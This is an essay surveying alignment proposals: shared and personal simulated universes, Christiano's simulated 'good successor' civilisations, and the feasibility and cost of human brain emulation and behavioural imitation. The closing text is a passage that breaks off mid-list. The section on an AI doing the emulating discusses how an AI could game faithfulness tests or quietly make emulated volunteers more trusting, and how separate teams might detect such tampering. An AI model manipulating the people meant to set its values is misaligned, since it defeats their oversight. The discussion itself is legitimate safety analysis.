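One participant said it is easy to design a world acceptable to one person but impossible to design one acceptable to everyone. They suggested an "Archipelago" of many virtual realities, in which people could move freely and build a new one if none suited them. cousin_it agreed that almost everyone could probably accept some version of this, but said it would need much more detail, down to the physics.

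The name comes from *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found the same utopia in three political traditions. The philosopher Robert Nozick had proposed it forty years earlier as the culmination of libertarian principles, and the blogger Mencius Moldbug later did so as the culmination of conservative ones. Alexander had invented a role-playing game around it on liberal principles, without knowing of either proposal. In his version, small communities live by their own rules under a central body called UniGov. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* explains that UniGov may overrule a community only to protect its members' right to leave. Without that right, communities could enslave people or oppress minorities.

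The designers of a simulation could protect the right to leave better than any government can, by giving every avatar an exit that no other inhabitant can block. *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* objects that Alexander's thought experiment is too artificial to teach anything about real politics. This objection matters less for a virtual world, because its designers could create those artificial conditions.

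*Exit Voice and Empire* (2014) contrasts "exit", or leaving a group, with "voice", which means changing it from within by voting, complaining or persuading. Exit is faster and more peaceful, and the Archipelago relies on it, but people who leave may lose their friends and everything they have built. When cousin_it proposed giving everyone controls that others could not take away, a critic pointed out that victims of online harassment can already switch off their computers, and asked whether that works well. A child who has learned to fear every other community may be free to leave but never think of doing so. Designers would therefore have to decide when children may leave and what every community must tell them about the alternatives.

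In *Diaspora*, the novel that had influenced Yudkowsky, communities of software people differ even in their physics. In one, bodies pass through each other because the inhabitants consider physical contact coercive. Another has realistic physics because its scientists want an intuitive feel for it. People who move between communities need either surgery on their minds or software that translates their movements. The unmodified brains in cousin_it's scenario could not have the surgery, which limits how different the islands could be.

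### Simulated civilisations as heirs

In a 2018 thought experiment, Christiano used simulated societies to choose who should inherit the world. He asked whether some AIs would be "good successors", to which people could reasonably hand the universe even though the AIs were not trying to do what humans want. Handing control to a good successor had to be better than a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

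He warned against confusing an AI that deserves kindness with one that deserves control. People who expect to be happy with whatever AIs choose to do tend to think of them as children. Christiano thought it just as accurate to think of corporations, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. But he also doubted that every unaligned AI would be a bad successor, and described a deliberately implausible way to make a good one:

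1. Simulate a planet like Earth, and restart it until evolution produces a civilisation.
2. Test whether the civilisation is "nice".
3. If it is, show its members the real world when they are slightly less advanced than we are, and give them control.

The newcomers might manage the future better than humans because they would run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than biological people. Ecological disaster would not threaten them directly, and they would not think much more slowly than any AI they built.

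If every civilisation did this, each would give up its home and receive another inside somebody else's simulation. Christiano thought this exchange far better than everyone accepting a 10% risk of extinction. The test is meant to stop selfish civilisations from profiting. Suppose that 50 of 100 civilisations are nice and hand over their worlds, while the other 50 keep theirs. If the nice ones choose heirs at random from the same population, 25 of the 50 worlds go to selfish civilisations, which end up with 75 in all. With a perfect test, all 50 go to nice civilisations. The test adds to the simulators' work, because if only one civilisation in ten is nice, they need about ten attempts to find an heir.

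"Nice" here means willing to hand over control in the same way, and therefore willing to test others for niceness. One reader pointed out that handing control to a civilisation that would pass it to anybody is no better than choosing at random. The definition is circular, and simulation alone cannot show whether a civilisation meets it, because simulators need a larger computer than any civilisation they simulate has. They would have to predict the civilisation's choice from smaller experiments. Christiano guessed that aliens could predict what modern humanity would do without simulating more than 100,000 people at once. The reader thought that understanding the social life of aliens might be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano was more optimistic because the simulators could rerun events under many conditions and even recruit some of the aliens to explain them.

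*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a 2023 analysis written partly with language models, complains that Christiano relies heavily on the word "nice" but says little about how to measure it. It adds that a civilisation might fake niceness. Even passing the test without faking would prove little, because a civilisation could deal fairly with its equals and still treat its own animals or servants with great cruelty. Simulators who cared about that cruelty would have to add it to the test, which would mean writing down their values again.

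Christiano also argued that people have a selfish reason to take part. They can't tell whether their civilisation is running the test or taking it, and if it is taking the test, they get out by behaving well. *You can in fact bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* later applied similar reasoning to AIs. If successful civilisations simulate many worlds in which a young species builds an AI, an unaligned AI may conclude that it is probably in one of them and spare humanity to pass the test. Christiano had explicitly distinguished his argument, which was about how people should act, from attempts to constrain an AI in this way.

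He called his plan "completely insane" and hopelessly impractical. He preferred an aligned AI, which would leave people time to think before they did anything irreversible. He tentatively estimated that good successors could recover 25% of the value that unaligned AI would otherwise lose, but said more thought might move the figure to 0% or above 90%. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that many people underestimate the moral value of unaligned AIs because they picture an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If that is right, a good successor may not require simulated evolution.

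### One universe for each person

CEV has to combine the wishes of people who disagree. In *Personal Universes* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed avoiding this step by giving everyone an "individual simulated universe" that adapts to that person's values. He divided the alignment of AI with many people into three tasks: learning what each person values, merging the results, and building a system that acts on them. He considered merging the hardest, citing centuries of moral philosophy and the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on the limits of voting, and he assumed that the other two tasks would be solved.

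The inhabitants could be emulations or biological people whose bodies robots look after. One person could be king and another a slave, and a universe could include unfairness and pain if its owner wanted them. Yampolskiy also imagined an undo button for experiences people regret. Inhabitants could visit each other's universes and adopt new values there. Two people could share a universe if they settled on values that satisfied both, though it would suit each of them somewhat less well, and they would need the option of a "divorce".

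The assumption about learning values leaves much unsolved. Yampolskiy noted that users may have to state their wishes precisely while the AI is still imperfect, and he quoted one attempt, the Open-Source Wish Project's wish for immortality. It runs to more than 200 words and covers the speed at which wounds heal, a phrase to repeat five times to become younger, and the definition of a year. The wish protects the wisher only from illness or pain lasting more than ten days in a row or fifteen days in a year, so it would still allow two weeks of severe pain every year. Yampolskiy conceded that it was far from foolproof.

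Separate universes also have to share the same computers. Yampolskiy cited an estimate by Bostrom that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of them, but he listed resource allocation as an unsolved problem. Equal shares would not solve it, because he allowed emulations from different points in one person's life to have their own universes. If ten people share 1,000 units of computing power equally, each has 100. If one of them then makes 90 copies, there are 100 people with 10 units each. The copier and the copies together hold 910 units, and everyone else has lost 90% of their share. Giving each original person a fixed share would prevent this, but the copies would then be poor, much as in Hanson's economy. Somebody has to choose a rule that applies to everyone, so some merging of values is still needed.

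The other inhabitants cause a similar problem. Yampolskiy suggested filling a universe with characters who behave like people but have no experiences. Suppose Ruth wants to live with Tom, and Tom wants to live alone. If the Tom in Ruth's universe is one of these characters, she is not living with anybody. If he is an emulation of the real Tom, he will want to be alone too. The AI could alter the emulation until he loved her, but it would then be designing a person for someone else's benefit. If the inhabitants can suffer, the AI has to weigh their interests against the owner's, which brings back the conflict between values that separate universes were supposed to prevent.

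Yampolskiy claimed that his approach is strictly better for everyone except those who want others to be less satisfied. But people can have other reasons to care about what happens in someone else's universe. A mother may want her son to have real friends, and many people would object to torture in a private world if the victims were conscious. Yudkowsky's earlier objection also applies, because people who start out in separate universes have no obvious way to revise the rules between them.

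### The rules already contain values

A critic of the virtual utopia told cousin_it that deciding which conscious experiences should exist amounts to writing down human values. Some people dream of unicorns, others of domination, and a few want hells, so designers need values to decide whether to allow the hells. cousin_it accepted that designing the world was a political problem and suggested, half seriously, giving it to a UN committee, since even a decision that made many people suffer might be better than one that killed everybody.

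The abortion example supports the critic. Designers who have the AI create a child's brain at birth impose their own answer to the question of when life begins. Similarly, cousin_it expected inhabitants to negotiate about how many people there should be, but the designers' rules for creating new brains would limit what the inhabitants could agree on. Still, the objection does not show that a simulated world is as hard to describe as everything people value. People write national constitutions, which also contain values, without first agreeing on a theory of the good.

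People can also amend constitutions, but in cousin_it's version the inhabitants could not change the AI's values, so any mistake in the rules would be permanent. If they could, the designers would have to prevent value drift and stop the AI from manipulating the inhabitants' reasoning, which the critic regarded as the main difficulty with CEV. cousin_it hoped people could take their time over politics once the immediate danger had passed, but they could do so only within the original rules.

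A 2025 proposal takes the opposite approach by giving everyone a "change button". When about half of the voters press it, people can switch off or redesign the AI. They also check once a year that they can still manage without it. This would make mistakes easier to correct, but it depends on an AI that cooperates when people change it, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. It also gives majorities great power over minorities. If people lived entirely inside a simulation that the AI maintained, they could not safely switch the AI off.

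### Who controls the computers

"If someone controls your reality, you're powerless," one participant told cousin_it. cousin_it replied that ordinary humans will be powerless in any world that contains much more intelligent beings, unless people stop all such beings from appearing or enhance everybody. cousin_it thought that stopping them was unrealistic but that enhancing everybody might work. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects superintelligence anyway, but it leaves out the people who write the rules before the AI starts, who could give themselves privileges that no inhabitant could ever detect or remove.

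Free movement does not help, because people can move between islands but cannot leave the archipelago. Yampolskiy puts a superintelligence in charge of the physical world, as a kind of operating system for all the simulated universes, and leaves the security of the computers to future work. He expects the physical world to be easier to secure once most people, with their complicated preferences, have moved out. But that would also leave fewer people outside to notice a failure. His claim that an AI's failure would harm only its own simulated universe is hard to accept, because the AI runs on physical computers and might affect whatever else depends on them.

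In Christiano's thought experiment, the simulators have complete power over the simulated civilisation until they hand over control to it. After that they have none, so the civilisation has no need to keep any promise it made during the test.

### People who want the real world

Nozick had also asked whether people would enter a machine that gave them any experience they wanted. Many would refuse because they want to do things and know people, not just feel as though they do. Several readers raised versions of this objection to cousin_it's plan. One pointed out that the inhabitants would have to give up studying fundamental physics, since the physics around them would be invented, and suggested a safe box for experiments on real physics. cousin_it thought that making the box safe would be harder than the rest of the plan. Another reader mentioned people who want to pray to the right god.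 cousin_it replied that they could keep praying in the virtual world, but that would not satisfy people who need someone to hear their prayers.

The objection is weaker against a shared world. In cousin_it's version, the other people are real, and inhabitants can make friends and keep promises. They still lose contact with the physical universe and the choice to stay in it, because the AI's goal makes no exception for anyone who declines to move.

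Yampolskiy thought it would probably be better for users to forget that they were in a simulation, so that they would not come to feel that nothing outside their own minds was real. This conflicts with his aim of satisfying each person's values, because deceiving someone who wants to live in the real world does not give them what they want. In the gentler 2025 proposal, people enter a simulated copy of Earth from an armchair and leave by opening their eyes. The simulation is then a place to visit, but everyone's body remains in a physical world that somebody still has to govern and protect.

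### Building dangerous AI again

A simulated world does little for safety if its inhabitants can build another dangerous AI in it. cousin_it expected to prevent this through the world's physics, since a game can give people ways to settle their disputes without letting them start an intelligence explosion. One participant thought that whoever runs a simulation could easily limit the power and complexity of anything in it. If inhabitants can build computers that run any program, the designers must cap the computers' speed and memory, and nobody knows how low the cap would have to be.

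Personal universes carry more risk because their owners can ask for almost anything. Yampolskiy expected some people with extreme preferences to try to sabotage other universes or the physical world. He also advised against letting universes compete and evolve, because their AIs might become adversaries that even the superintelligence in charge could not restrain. Protecting everyone else again requires a common rule, so an owner who wanted a dangerous AI could not have a universe that fit their wishes perfectly.

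One reader worried that Christiano's simulated civilisation might build its own AI before the test was over. Stopping the simulation earlier avoids that but gives the simulators less evidence about how the civilisation would behave. Once the civilisation controls the real world, it has to solve the alignment problem itself. Christiano thought this would be easier for it than for humans, because it could think at nearly the speed of its machines.

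## Whether human brains can be emulated in time (2008 to 2026)

The proposals differ in how much neuroscience they require. HCH and QACI need no emulation, and Christiano's 2012 definition needs only recordings of one brain. Nesov's plan for an emulated research team needs emulations that actually run, as does any plan for uploaded people to supervise an AI. These plans are useful only if emulation arrives before somebody builds a powerful AI without it, or if people can trust the AI to develop emulation for them.

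### What an emulation needs

After a workshop in Oxford in 2007, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a roadmap for the technology. On their account an emulation needs:

1. A scan. Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and image them finely enough to show the *synapses*, the contacts through which neurons influence each other.
2. A translation. Software follows each cell from slice to slice, identifies its type and its synapses, and estimates the numbers a model needs, such as how strongly one neuron excites another.
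3. Computing power. A computer updates every neuron and synapse, perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times per simulated second.
4. A body and an environment, so that the brain model receives signals from senses and has something to act on.

They expected simulating the body and environment to take relatively little computing power. A game engine would be good enough for testing, and a world that seemed real to every sense would take several hundred trillion operations per second, far fewer than the brain model.

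Sandberg and Bostrom, like Hanson, thought that researchers could copy a brain without understanding it as a whole. This relies on *scale separation*, the assumption that below some level of detail the smaller processes no longer matter individually. Computers have this property, but turbulent water doesn't. A program can therefore reproduce an old computer's logic and ignore the currents in its chips. If the brain has no such level, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

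The roadmap also distinguishes a "species generic" emulation, which behaves and learns like a human, from an "individual" emulation, which keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. Even an individual emulation may not be accurate enough to define an AI's goal, because a long deliberation could magnify small differences between the emulation and the person.

### Estimates of computing power

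The computing requirement depends on the level of detail at which scale separation occurs. Most workshop participants expected that level to be in one of the first three rows of this table, which gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for emulating a human brain at normal speed. In each row, the earlier date is extrapolated from supercomputers and the later one from ordinary computers.

| What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year when $1 million buys the processing power |
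|---|---|---|---|
| When neurons fire, and the state of their synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| Also voltages, currents and ion channels within each cell | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| Also the concentrations of many chemicals | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |
| Every single molecule | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 to 2201 |

A budget of $1 billion would bring the dates forward by 11 to 19 years. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the level of detail in the second row is sufficient, human emulation should be possible before mid-century.

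The date of 2019 was far too early. According to a 2026 memo on whether emulation could reduce the risks from AI, the H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 67 trillion relevant operations per second. Meeting the requirement in the first row would take about 15,000 of these chips. To fit a budget of $1 million, each would have to cost $67, about the price of renting one for a day and a half.

Better software may matter more than cheaper chips. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so a program can skip a synapse until a signal reaches it. With this and other savings, the memo's author estimated that a model with fairly detailed neurons needs at most about 10¹⁸ operations per second, a ten-thousandth of the figure in the second row. Memory then becomes the limit, because the computer must store the state of every synapse, active or not. That takes 10,000 to 40,000 chips for one person.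 The author used the AI model Claude for many of these calculations and called them rough.

### Worms, flies and a cubic millimetre of cortex

A *connectome* is a map of a brain's neurons and their connections. The roundworm *C. elegans*, Porter's example of a simple creature to be friendly to, has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its connectome for nearly forty years. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), models based on it now reproduce specific behaviours in a simulated body. The most advanced model can crawl, but it can't learn because its synapses never change, and it doesn't represent any particular worm.

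The fruit fly's brain is about 460 times larger. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium completed an adult connectome with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Imaging a whole fly brain produces about 106 terabytes of data, according to *On human nanoscale synaptome*.

Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes recording about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched images, then reconstructing the same tissue, with over 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Very few datasets combine neural activity and structure from the same animal.

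The human fragment came from a 45-year-old woman whose surgeons had to remove healthy-looking tissue to reach the source of her epilepsy. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team cut the fragment into 5,019 slices, each about 34 nanometres thick. The sample measured 1.05 cubic millimetres and contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. The images took up 1.4 petabytes.

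The software that traced the cells made many mistakes. When people checked 104 neurons, they corrected an average of 257 places per cell where the software had joined separate objects and 504 where it had split a single object. In another check, the software had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses and 35% of the inhibitory ones. Inhibitory synapses damp activity, so a model missing a third of them would probably behave quite differently from the original.

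Mapping is getting cheaper, though. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome and roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Recordings of living brains have improved too, but nobody has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

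### A virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, claimed to have emulated a fly. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). He said the fly could not form long-term memories, and he didn't explain how the 91% was measured. In the company's video a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats.

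Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the method. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons, each of which adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The body has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
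2. The brain model calculates how the activity spreads through the connectome.
3. The program reads a few *descending neurons*, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "turn left" or "groom".
4. Controllers that had learned to imitate real flies carry out the movement, which changes what the fly senses.

The team chose the conversion in the third step by hand. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but the program uses only a handful. The simulated eyes barely affect what the fly does. Eon's engineers acknowledged these limitations and wrote that the result did not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour.

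*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the controllers produce most of the visible behavior. A living fly coordinates its legs with about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, which Eon's model leaves out. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk would produce much the same video. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls for the field to agree on criteria for success before anyone claims to have uploaded an animal.

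In *The digital sphinx*, University of Washington biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and trained a separate network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked, but a worm has no legs, so the walking must have come from the training. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agreeing that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy".

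The sphinx shows that a lifelike walk is no evidence for the brain model behind it, but Eon's model had correctly predicted which neurons respond to certain tastes and touches before anyone gave it a body. A useful test would be to randomly shuffle the model's connections and see how much worse the fly behaves. One neuroscientist told The Transmitter that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to know.

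### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

Eon's model sets the strength of each connection by counting synapses. Real synapses also differ in chemistry, and electron microscopes show their shapes but not most of their molecules.

A participant in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 discussion of a plan to upload humans, argued that the molecules that matter for fast thought are probably those in membranes and synapses. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster. In that time chemicals can cross only the tiny gap at a synapse, so everything else must be electrical, and voltage differences exist only across membranes. But membranes contain many kinds of protein that control when a neuron fires, and a scan would have to measure the amount and location of each kind. The participant gave a 70% chance that this measurement would prove a serious obstacle, and a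 30% chance that glia, the brain's other cells, would. Another participant replied that glia affect how synapses change and how fast signals travel, so the argument from speed may not rule them out.

Learning is harder to reproduce. A model with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. Even the hour each Hugh has in HCH would be too long for it. To let an emulation learn, researchers need to know how each kind of synapse changes over hours and days. They can't observe these changes in detail because the methods that show such detail destroy the tissue.

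Small errors in these rules could matter a great deal. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and a change to a single enzyme can affect how people feel, learn or think. According to the 2026 memo, an emulation with slightly wrong rules would therefore probably resemble a person after long exposure to a drug, recognisable but altered, though old friends might not notice the change in a conversation.

These findings also bear on Christiano's assumption that enough recordings would single out the right model of a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings alone often fail to determine a model's parameters, and that researchers also need to stimulate or silence chosen neurons and observe the effects. Researchers can do this in worms, but for a human brain they would have to disturb billions of neurons in a living person.

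### The size of a human brain, and the speed of an emulation

The cubic millimetre of cortex gives a sense of the scale. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so images at the same resolution would come to

1.4 petabytes ÷ 1.05 × 1.2 million ≈ 1.6 million petabytes,

or 1.6 zettabytes. (Rounding the sample to exactly one cubic millimetre gives 1.7.) The finished map would be far smaller. With 170 trillion synapses and about 100 bits for each, it would fill roughly 2 petabytes, and the laboratory could delete the images. That would be a gamble, since the scan destroys the brain and nobody could go back for a detail that later turned out to matter.

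Experts spent 3.5 hours per neuron checking the map of the human sample by hand. At that rate, checking all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. Better software should remove most of this labour, but someone still has to slice and photograph the tissue. By the memo's estimate, doing this for a human brain with current electron microscopes would take 190,000 machine-years and cost about $100 billion. *Expansion microscopy*, which swells the tissue in a gel until ordinary light can resolve the synapses, might reduce this to 16,000 machine-years and $4 billion once engineers have optimised it.

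Proposals for long deliberation also assume that emulations run fast. At 1,000 times human speed, 100 years of thought take 36.5 days. At Hanson's factor of 260, they take about 20 weeks. The memo's author thought five times human speed was more realistic for current hardware, which would stretch the century to 20 years. Thousands of chips must exchange results after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and the messages take time to travel. The largest simulation so far, with 86 billion very simple neurons on 14,000 chips, ran at about 1/120 of real speed, so a century of thought would take 12,000 years.

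Renting the chips for one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, so the 20-year run would cost about $7 billion for a single person. The HCH tree of 111,111 people with an hour each would cost between $0.9 billion and $4.4 billion per question, depending on speed. Future chips designed for brains could change these figures completely, and researchers might train a smaller network to reproduce an emulation's behaviour. No one knows whether such a copy would still think like the original after ten years.

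### The case for emulation first

People worried about AI usually want to slow it down or speed up safety research. Emulation seems to offer another option, which is to upload existing safety researchers and run them faster. An upload would start with human values, whereas a language model's values depend on how well its training worked. Andregg argues that uploads would also let ordinary people keep up with superintelligent machines.

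The researcher known as davidad presented a plan along these lines at a 2023 workshop of the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the workshop as a sign of renewed interest in emulation. davidad thought that, with unlimited funding, the plan might produce human uploads before 2040. The plan relies on expansion microscopy with fluorescent labels for the membrane proteins. Chemists would wash out one set of labels and apply the next, or combine several colours into a kind of barcode. X-rays from a particle accelerator might scan a whole brain in about a year, but they can distinguish few kinds of label.

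To find mistakes early, the team would practise on *organoids*, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. They could record all of a living organoid's activity, slice and scan it, and see whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recordings. This would test most of the process cheaply. But an organoid has no behaviour, so nobody could check whether the model remembers what the organoid had learned, as they might with a worm.

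Participants in the 2023 discussion expected AI to help with some parts of brain emulation sooner than others. It already traces cells in images, and they expected it to help next with modelling neural activity and then with microscope design. They thought manufacturing, experiments and working out what a failed model is missing would remain difficult for AI the longest. One feared that researchers would keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fitted the data well.

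### Why emulation may come too late

Specialists give later dates than davidad does. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, guessed that a convincing mouse emulation might come in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he allowed for another 20 to 50 years for the human one. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says "likely a few decades away".

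AI developers replace their leading models every few months, while nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. The memo predicted that AI would match human abilities within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. The forecasts for emulation and AI could each be badly wrong, but under them uploads would come first only if emulation arrived near the early end of its range and AI near the late end of its own.

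If advanced AI arrives before emulation, it could speed up emulation, but cells would still take months to grow and tissue would have to be imaged under a microscope. The memo allows 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons change, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human. The total would be about half a year with extraordinary luck, and more likely over a year. By then, the author argues, machines would do any intellectual job more cheaply than an emulation. An upload, which requires slicing a person's brain, would be worth having only where the task calls for a particular person or for human values, and living people can supply both.

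This argument is strong against using uploads as a workforce but weaker against using them as judges, since people may care who decides their future even if a machine could predict the decision. The author set aside any role for emulations after the first years of advanced AI, and a deliberation meant to last centuries could begin then. In the meantime, someone would have to keep the world safe using an AI whose goal did not come from uploads.

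### Partial emulations

A critic of emulation research thinks the attempt itself would do harm. A finished upload might help a great deal, but science moves in small steps, so researchers would first learn to reproduce parts of the brain, such as the way a region learns. AI developers could use those discoveries without waiting for a complete emulation. On this view, the research makes the world more dangerous until it fully succeeds, and most projects never do.

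Researchers may be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, which would make the problem worse. Suppose they can't work out how human synapses change over a week, so they train an artificial learning rule until the model performs well. The model may pass for human over 30 seconds and then become steadily stranger. Training a model to be useful is easier than training it to copy a human faithfully, so the result would be an AI that grows more capable while there is less and less reason to think it has human values.

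Andregg's announcement gives the worry some support by listing the discovery of evolution's "intelligence algorithms" among the benefits of Eon's work. How much harm that discovery would do depends on whether AI developers still have much to learn from brains. The 2026 memo suggests they don't, and estimates that $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI by roughly one day. The critic concedes that mapping the brain's connections without decoding how it learns may be fairly safe. Scanning is also one of the slow steps, so there is a reasonable case for doing it early and leaving the learning rules until later.

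### Whether a slowdown would help

An international agreement to slow AI would give emulation more time, provided the agreement lasted. If the agreement has a chance *h* of collapsing in any month and emulation needs *T* months, the chance of finishing in time is about e^(−*hT*). The memo sets *T* at 12 months, assuming that AI can already do most of the research when the slowdown starts. With a 1 in 12 chance of collapse each month, emulation would then have about a 37% chance of arriving in time.

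Spending money beforehand would hardly change that. The author estimated that $100 million would bring emulation forward by 0.3 months, which raises the probability by at most 0.3 ÷ (2.72 × 12), or about 0.9 percentage points. The author also gave only a 1% chance that emulations are useful and countries agree to such a halt, and made clear that those last figures are guesses.

If the slowdown instead stops AI before it can take over the research, scientists face something like Schons's timetable. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 32% chance of lasting the 22 years to 2048. If emulation takes 20 years longer, the chance that the agreement lasts until then falls to 12%. A pause of a few months would achieve nothing for emulation, but a stable agreement over several decades could allow emulation to arrive first, especially if some of the money now going into AI went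 to neuroscience. The agreement would also have to cover brain-inspired AI, because developers could otherwise use partial emulations to get around it.

### If an AI does the emulating

Nesov wanted the AI to supply whatever emulation technology was missing, and on current forecasts that may be the only way to get uploads soon. Having the AI do this work would solve the shortage of researchers, but it would also give the AI control over the people who are supposed to determine its values. Developers would have to trust the AI with their minds before it had good values of its own.

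Suppose developers tell a powerful AI to scan ten volunteers, build faithful emulations and let them deliberate. The AI needs a definition of "faithful", and Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard way to measure it. If the developers use a test, the AI may build emulations that are good at passing it but not faithful. An emulation passes the test Sandberg and Bostrom describe if people who know the original talk to it and can't tell the difference. A skilled mimic might pass that test without sharing the volunteer's values.

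An AI that already had aims of its own could do something worse by building the simulated people to be slightly more trusting. It then wouldn't need the clever argument that Dai feared. As with simulation warfare, a rule against input would not help.

Such a change would be hard to spot. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so two perfect emulations of one person would soon think different thoughts. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation behave in ways the original might have. If a volunteer's emulation comes to favour handing power to the AI, an examiner can't easily tell whether the AI caused the change.

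Developers could reduce the risk by keeping the AI's role small. Much of the work may need nothing more capable than programs that trace cells in microscope images, which do not make plans about the world. Developers could also hold back some recordings of each volunteer's brain and check whether the emulation predicts them. Separate teams with different AIs could build several emulations from one scan and run each many times. If one AI tampered with the emulations it helped build, their answers should shift in a consistent direction instead of scattering as they would from noise. These checks would fail if the AIs cooperated or shared a flaw, and the recordings would cover days of ordinary life rather than centuries of deliberation.

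Copying a brain is still a narrower task than deciding what is good, and people can check at least part of the result. But the AI might know that an emulation is wrong even when every test looks fine, so it would also have to report its own mistakes. This is ARC's problem of getting an AI to tell people what it knows. Developers who could build an AI that reliable could also ask it to help with alignment without scanning anyone. The remaining reason to emulate people would be to let them decide for themselves what is good, instead of relying on the AI's prediction of what they would decide.

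## Imitating people from their behaviour (2022 to 2026)

Imitating a person doesn't require the expensive and destructive brain scan that an emulation needs. Developers record what the person says and does, train a model to predict it, and use the model wherever they would have used the emulation. They can make many copies, keep them working for longer than the person could, and run them as fast as the hardware allows. HCHᴾ, the trainable version of Christiano's tree, already relied on such predictions, each covering an hour of a person's work.

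Collecting the data to imitate a person costs little. In one study, researchers paid each participant $60 for a two-hour interview and some surveys, then built a rough imitation of each one. Language models already stand in for people in surveys, experiments and small simulated towns, so researchers can compare imitations with the people they imitate, which nobody can yet do with a human emulation.

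### Emulation as an existence proof

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, makes an ambitious case for imitation that starts from brain emulation. If researchers scanned a person's brain and ran the copy faster, they would have an agent that was more capable than the person but still cared about the same things. The post presents this as an existence proof that a smarter agent can share somebody's values, even though nobody can build one this way yet.

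The proof depends on how the copy and the original treat each other. A copy that had to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take over the original's life. The author would not exploit a copy, does not expect to scheme against the original after becoming one, and half-seriously practises by not squashing bugs. The copy and the original would both want to protect the same family and learn the answers to the same mathematical problems. A wish to take part in person is harder to share, because it isn't clear how far the copy's work would satisfy the original.

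The author makes four claims of increasing reach:

- *Weak upload sufficiency*: a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original.
- *Strong upload sufficiency*: an emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original.
- *Weak upload necessity*: in practice, it is very hard to build a smarter agent that shares a person's values unless it contains an emulation of that person.
- *Strong upload necessity*: it is impossible to build a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation.

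The author is confident about weak sufficiency. An emulation that came to control the world would protect its original, unless someone had driven it insane, for example by running it 10,000 times faster than everything around it. Strong sufficiency holds for only some people, and probably not forever. The copy would have to keep studying the original to know what they want, and the author expects near-perfect alignment to decay into the weaker kind.

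Weak necessity connects emulation with imitation. If an AI learns what its owner wants by watching her, more varied tasks require a more detailed model of her, because the AI has to predict her preferences in more situations. The model can leave out how she bends her wrist when she flosses, but on this view it will probably still end up as a full emulation, which would make a successful alignment method a slow way to upload somebody. Until then, the AI is a partial upload, and it has to know that it is unfinished so that it doesn't kill her before it has learned what it needs.

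Parents seem to be a counterexample, since they care for their children without emulating them. The author replies that parents partly shape their children's values to match their own, and that close friends get on by modelling each other in detail. These replies support the idea that looking after somebody requires a good model of them, but they don't show that the model has to be complete, and a parent's model of a child is far from complete. The author knows of no airtight mathematical argument either way.

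### Training the imitation

Without a scanner, the program has to learn the person gradually. The proposal in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* comes down to five steps:

1. Place the person in a carefully built environment, and record what reaches them and what they do.
2. Record their brain activity and other bodily signals at the same time.
3. Train a new model to predict the person's next action from these recordings.
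4. As training goes on, give the model older and older brain recordings.
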